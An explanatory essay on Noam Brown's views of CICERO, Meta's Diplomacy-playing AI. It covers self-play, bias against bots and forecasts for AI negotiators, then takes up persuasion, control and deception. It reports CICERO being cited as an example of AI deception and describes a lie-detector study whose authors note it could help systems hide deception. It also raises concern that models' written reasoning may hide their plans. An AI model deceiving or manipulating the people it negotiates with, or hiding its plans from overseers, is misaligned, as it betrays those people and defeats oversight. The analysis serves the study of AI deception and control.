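Brown became a serious Diplomacy player through his work on CICERO. He had to know the game well enough to tell whether an unusual move by the system was a bug or a brilliant idea. He played in tournaments and watched expert commentary, and he kept playing after Meta released CICERO. In 2025 he won the World Diplomacy Championship. He told Latent Space that he did not use CICERO in the tournament, but that taking inspiration from its play had helped him.

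The championship takes place at a convention, where players meet in person and may face each other again, so a reputation for honesty should matter more there than in an anonymous blitz league. But when Brown explained his win, he talked about studying the game and learning from CICERO's unusual moves, and did not mention whether he had kept his promises.

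## What did Brown think CICERO meant for AI that negotiates with people?

Brown's main lesson from CICERO was that an AI cannot learn to negotiate with people by practising only against itself. In 2023 he thought AI was ready to negotiate prices but not contracts. In 2025 he presented CICERO's explicit plans as a way to keep a negotiating system under control.

### Why self-play is not enough

Brown explained on Latent Space that self-play in a two-player game with one winner finds a strategy called minimax. This is the strategy with the highest average score against the opponent's best response. For example, a rock-paper-scissors player who picks each option at random a third of the time breaks even on average against everyone. A bot can use such a strategy without any information about people. It wins less from a weak opponent than a bot that targets that opponent's mistakes, but the designers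 of poker bots accepted this in return for a strategy that was hard to exploit.

In Diplomacy, a guaranteed minimum result is worth almost nothing. In the worst case, all six other players attack France, and no strategy can save it. France does well only if some of them choose to help.

An example with invented scores shows how self-play can go wrong. Two allies must each decide, without talking, whether to attack Germany through Burgundy or Belgium. Each scores 1 if they pick the same route and 0 if they don't. A bot that practises with a copy of itself may settle on Burgundy and score 1 every time, so nothing in its training looks wrong. If people customarily choose Belgium, the bot scores 0 with every human ally until they stop working with it, and more practice with copies will not help.

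A bot that only copies people can learn their customs but not strong strategy. Brown told No Priors that the team had also tried pure imitation in chess and Go, using giant collections of human games. The bots fell short of expert play even when the researchers asked them to play like a grandmaster, because they did not plan. If the bot in the example above combined human data with self-play, as CICERO did, it would start from the human preference for Belgium and look for better ways to attack from there.

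This approach depends on a good model of people, and Brown's driving analogy in his interview with Imbue shows why the severity of a model's mistakes matters as well as their frequency. Suppose a model loses 1 point for wrongly predicting whether a driver will use the indicator and 100 points for wrongly predicting that the driver will go off a bridge. If it makes the first mistake 2% of the time, it loses an average of 0.02 points per prediction. If it makes the second 1% of the time, it loses 1 point, fifty times as much. Likewise, a negotiator that occasionally expects an absurd move from an ally may abandon a sound agreement to protect itself.

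Brown thought the lesson from CICERO applied beyond games. On No Priors, he gave the example of a self-driving car, which has to allow for human drivers who swerve into its lane. The comparison leaves out persuasion, though, because a negotiator tries to change what other people will do as well as predict it.

### Anger, and bias against bots

Brown kept CICERO's identity secret because he expected people to treat a known bot differently. The machine-made digest of his Lex Fridman Podcast interview, which is not in his own words, also mentions anger at an ally who takes advantage without needing to, and an "anti-AI bias" that leads people to unite against a bot.

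These two reactions are different problems, though the digest treats them as one. A bot can avoid anger by betraying its allies less often, but bias would hurt it even if it kept every promise.

The 24 games in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* offer some evidence of bias against AI. People lied to CICERO more than to each other and were more suspicious of it, although it broke fewer commitments than they did. But the players had to guess which opponents were bots, and CICERO's generic messages may have made it seem a poor ally whether or not they thought it was one. A cleaner test would be to send the same messages to two groups and tell only one that the sender was an AI.

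If the bias is real, an AI that openly bargains for someone will start at a disadvantage that CICERO did not have in its anonymous league.

### What Brown expected AI to negotiate

In February 2023 Sarah Guo asked Brown on No Priors when bots would negotiate with people. He said it depended on how narrow the subject was and how much the negotiator had to know about the world. He thought an AI could often "probably do better than a human" already at haggling over the price of a good. He was less sure about salaries, where he said it "might" do better. He thought contracts were still too subtle, and he did not expect AI to replace professional negotiators there yet. Guo said she and her co-host had heard from several people building price-negotiation agents, and Brown said that was the right call.

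He took a similar view of finance. Trading firms had told him that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, was usually not useful for trading, because markets respond to world events and past data stops being reliable. Contracts also must handle unfamiliar events, and Brown thought people were still much better than AI at learning from a few examples. He thought an experienced human partner would still help an AI in Diplomacy, but he expected that advantage to shrink as it had in chess.

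Brown cited no experiment for his forecast about prices, and CICERO is weaker evidence for it than it might seem. In the later games, CICERO seemed to win mainly through its moves, and people persuaded one another about twice as often as CICERO persuaded them. Jonathan May told USC Viterbi that what CICERO said during a game was "garbage", made up of things Diplomacy players had said before. A used-car buyer has no such moves to rely on and must work out how low the seller will go, then talk the seller down. CICERO's record gives little reason to expect either skill. Testing the forecast would require comparing the deals that AI and human buyers get from similar sellers.

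In June 2025, Brown told Latent Space that the newest language models were passing the Turing test, so trick questions would no longer expose them as AI. He had not tried OpenAI's reasoning models at Diplomacy himself, but he believed language models did not yet play it well. He wanted the leading models to play one another as a benchmark, and according to the show's notes, such a contest appeared at the AI Engineer World's Fair just afterwards. Several generations of models have followed, so his assessment applies only to mid-2025.

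A contest between different models is a poor test of whether honesty helps a model win, because a model that lies and wins may just be better at strategy. A fairer test would run the same model twice against the same opponents, once with permission to lie and once without.

DeepMind's *AI for the board game Diplomacy* describes earlier research on agents, not built on language models, that could break agreements with one another. Agents that did so gained an advantage, but it shrank dramatically when other agents punished them. This fits Brown's argument that honesty benefits a player who will need others' help again. The finding is less encouraging for price haggling, the task for which he thought AI was readiest, because a buyer and seller who never meet again have few ways to punish a lie.

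### Geopolitics and ethics

In the outline of the Lex Fridman Podcast episode, the segment on geopolitics starts at 2:09:26 and lasts just under five minutes, and the one on the ethics of AI starts at 2:20:12 and lasts about four. The digest lists helping real-world diplomats as a possible use of systems like CICERO and describes an AI's ability to deceive as a dilemma for designers and society. It does not make clear how much of this came from Brown and how much from Fridman.

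Brown's reasoning on No Priors is a better guide to his view of geopolitics. A treaty requires at least as much knowledge of the world as a commercial contract, so by his test the AI of 2023 could not have negotiated one. A planner like CICERO's also needs a score to maximise. The game Diplomacy gives every player a known goal and a score, but members of a government may disagree about its aims.

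### Persuasion and control

One of the Latent Space hosts asked Brown about the worry that a bot like CICERO is good at persuading people to help it win. Brown replied that many people in AI safety were happy with CICERO because it was "a very controllable system", in which concrete moves steered the language model. He said many researchers had told him that this might be a good way to make AI systems safe. But Park and colleagues, who also work on AI safety, treat CICERO as a leading example of deception.

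The Belgium test and the experts' check of unfiltered messages are fairly good evidence that CICERO's plans controlled what it said about its moves. May told USC Viterbi that its messages were "not reflective of what it's actually doing," which seems to contradict this, but his own study found few broken commitments in CICERO's messages to people. His criticism fits what CICERO said about its reasons and long-term aims better than its promises about particular moves.

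People can control an AI's messages without controlling its plan. Anyone who could read CICERO's plan might see that it was about to attack Italy, but the attack would go ahead unless somebody stopped it. Linking a message to a plan also doesn't make the message less persuasive, and an AI can still use a truthful offer to talk someone into a bad deal.

Most language models have no separate planner. Brown said on No Priors that getting them to reason step by step helped, but that they were mostly reproducing the kind of human reasoning in their training data.

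Brown later worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, which generate long reasoning before they answer, and Latent Space's notes put his remarks about CICERO under the claim that reasoning helps alignment. But CICERO's intent has only a limited similarity to these models' reasoning. The intent was a list of moves, which a program could compare with the draft message and the final orders. A reasoning model writes both its reasoning, in ordinary language, and its answer. The written reasoning may omit something that affected the answer, and it is harder for a program to check than a list of moves.

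Brown later told Latent Space that "harnesses", the extra software developers build around a model, are a crutch that better models will make unnecessary. He also used to think an AI needed an explicit model of the other players, but by 2025 he thought large models would come to understand other people's motives without one. CICERO relied on both extra software and explicit predictions of each player. If Brown is right, future negotiators may be more capable than CICERO but harder to inspect, because they will have no separate list of intended moves.

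CICERO's approach could still work for simple deals. A developer could store a buyer's top price and delivery date outside the language model, have the model write offers from those figures, and block any message that contradicts them. Contracts are harder because their exact wording matters so much, and no short list of terms captures all of it.

### Using CICERO to spot a deceptive offer

CICERO's planner can also help the person who receives an offer. In *Should I Trust You?* (2025), Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues used the planner's estimates of each player's future score to flag proposals that were too good to be true. Their software first converts a message into the moves the sender requests and promises. It then calculates three measures, shown here with invented scores.

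| Measure | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bait | Recipient's score from accepting an honest offer, minus its score from keeping to its own plan | 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05 |
| Switch | Recipient's score from accepting an honest offer, minus its score from accepting and being betrayed | 0.20 − 0.08 = 0.12 |
| Edge | Sender's score from betraying a recipient who accepts, minus its score if the recipient keeps to its own plan | 0.22 − 0.16 = 0.06 |

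The offer in the example is tempting, and if it is false, believing it would hurt the recipient and benefit the liar. A small neural network uses measures of all three, along with the message's wording, to determine whether to flag the message.

The researchers tested the detector on 1,000 messages from games between people who had marked their own lies. It caught 19 of the 80 lies (24%) and flagged only one truthful message. They also asked a language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, to judge the messages directly. It caught 55% of the lies, but it flagged almost half of all messages, and fewer than one in ten of those were lies. That model is small by current standards, so the comparison doesn't fairly test what language models can do in 2026.

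Twenty warnings are also a small sample. On a larger set of games from Meta, reviewers compared promises with players' final orders and judged 73% of the detector's warnings correct. This check counts any broken promise as deception, even if the sender was sincere when making it.

Wongkamjan and colleagues wanted to catch as many possible lies as they could, so that people would think before accepting an offer. Their detector's warnings are rarely wrong, but it misses about three-quarters of the lies. In 41 of the 61 cases it missed, the software had found no proposed moves to evaluate. A player who assumed that an offer was honest because no warning appeared would often be mistaken. The researchers have not yet tested whether the warnings help people in live games, and they acknowledge that their work might help future systems hide deception.

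In the one false alarm, Germany made Russia an offer and kept its word, even though it could have gained in the short term by betraying Russia. This shows that the three measures detect a player's incentive to cheat, not its intentions. That could be useful against a negotiator like CICERO, which may sincerely make a promise and then change its plan a minute later. The recipient needs to know whether keeping the promise will still suit the sender when the orders are due.

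### Cooperation among AI agents

Brown's more recent work is about AI agents that cooperate with each other. On Latent Space he compared today's AIs to cavemen. People achieved far more once billions of them had cooperated and competed over thousands of years, and he expected AIs could do the same.

He returned to the subject in September 2026 in Dwarkesh Patel's *Noam Brown – Agent swarms, alignment, & recursive self-improvement*. OpenAI had just solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with 10,000 agents working for 88 hours. Brown compared using many agents to founding a company with a group of people. The agents finish the work faster than one agent could, but less efficiently, because no single agent has all the information. He said the science on groups of this size was not yet very good.

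These remarks are about dividing up work, not CICERO. The 10,000 agents had a common task, whereas Diplomacy players always have a reason to turn on their allies. In his introduction, Patel separately asks how anyone will know that models are aligned, meaning that they pursue the aims people intend, before they start to improve themselves. One chapter of the interview is titled "Chain of thought is degrading". If models' written reasoning does become less informative, people will find it harder to check what an AI negotiator plans to do before it makes a promise.
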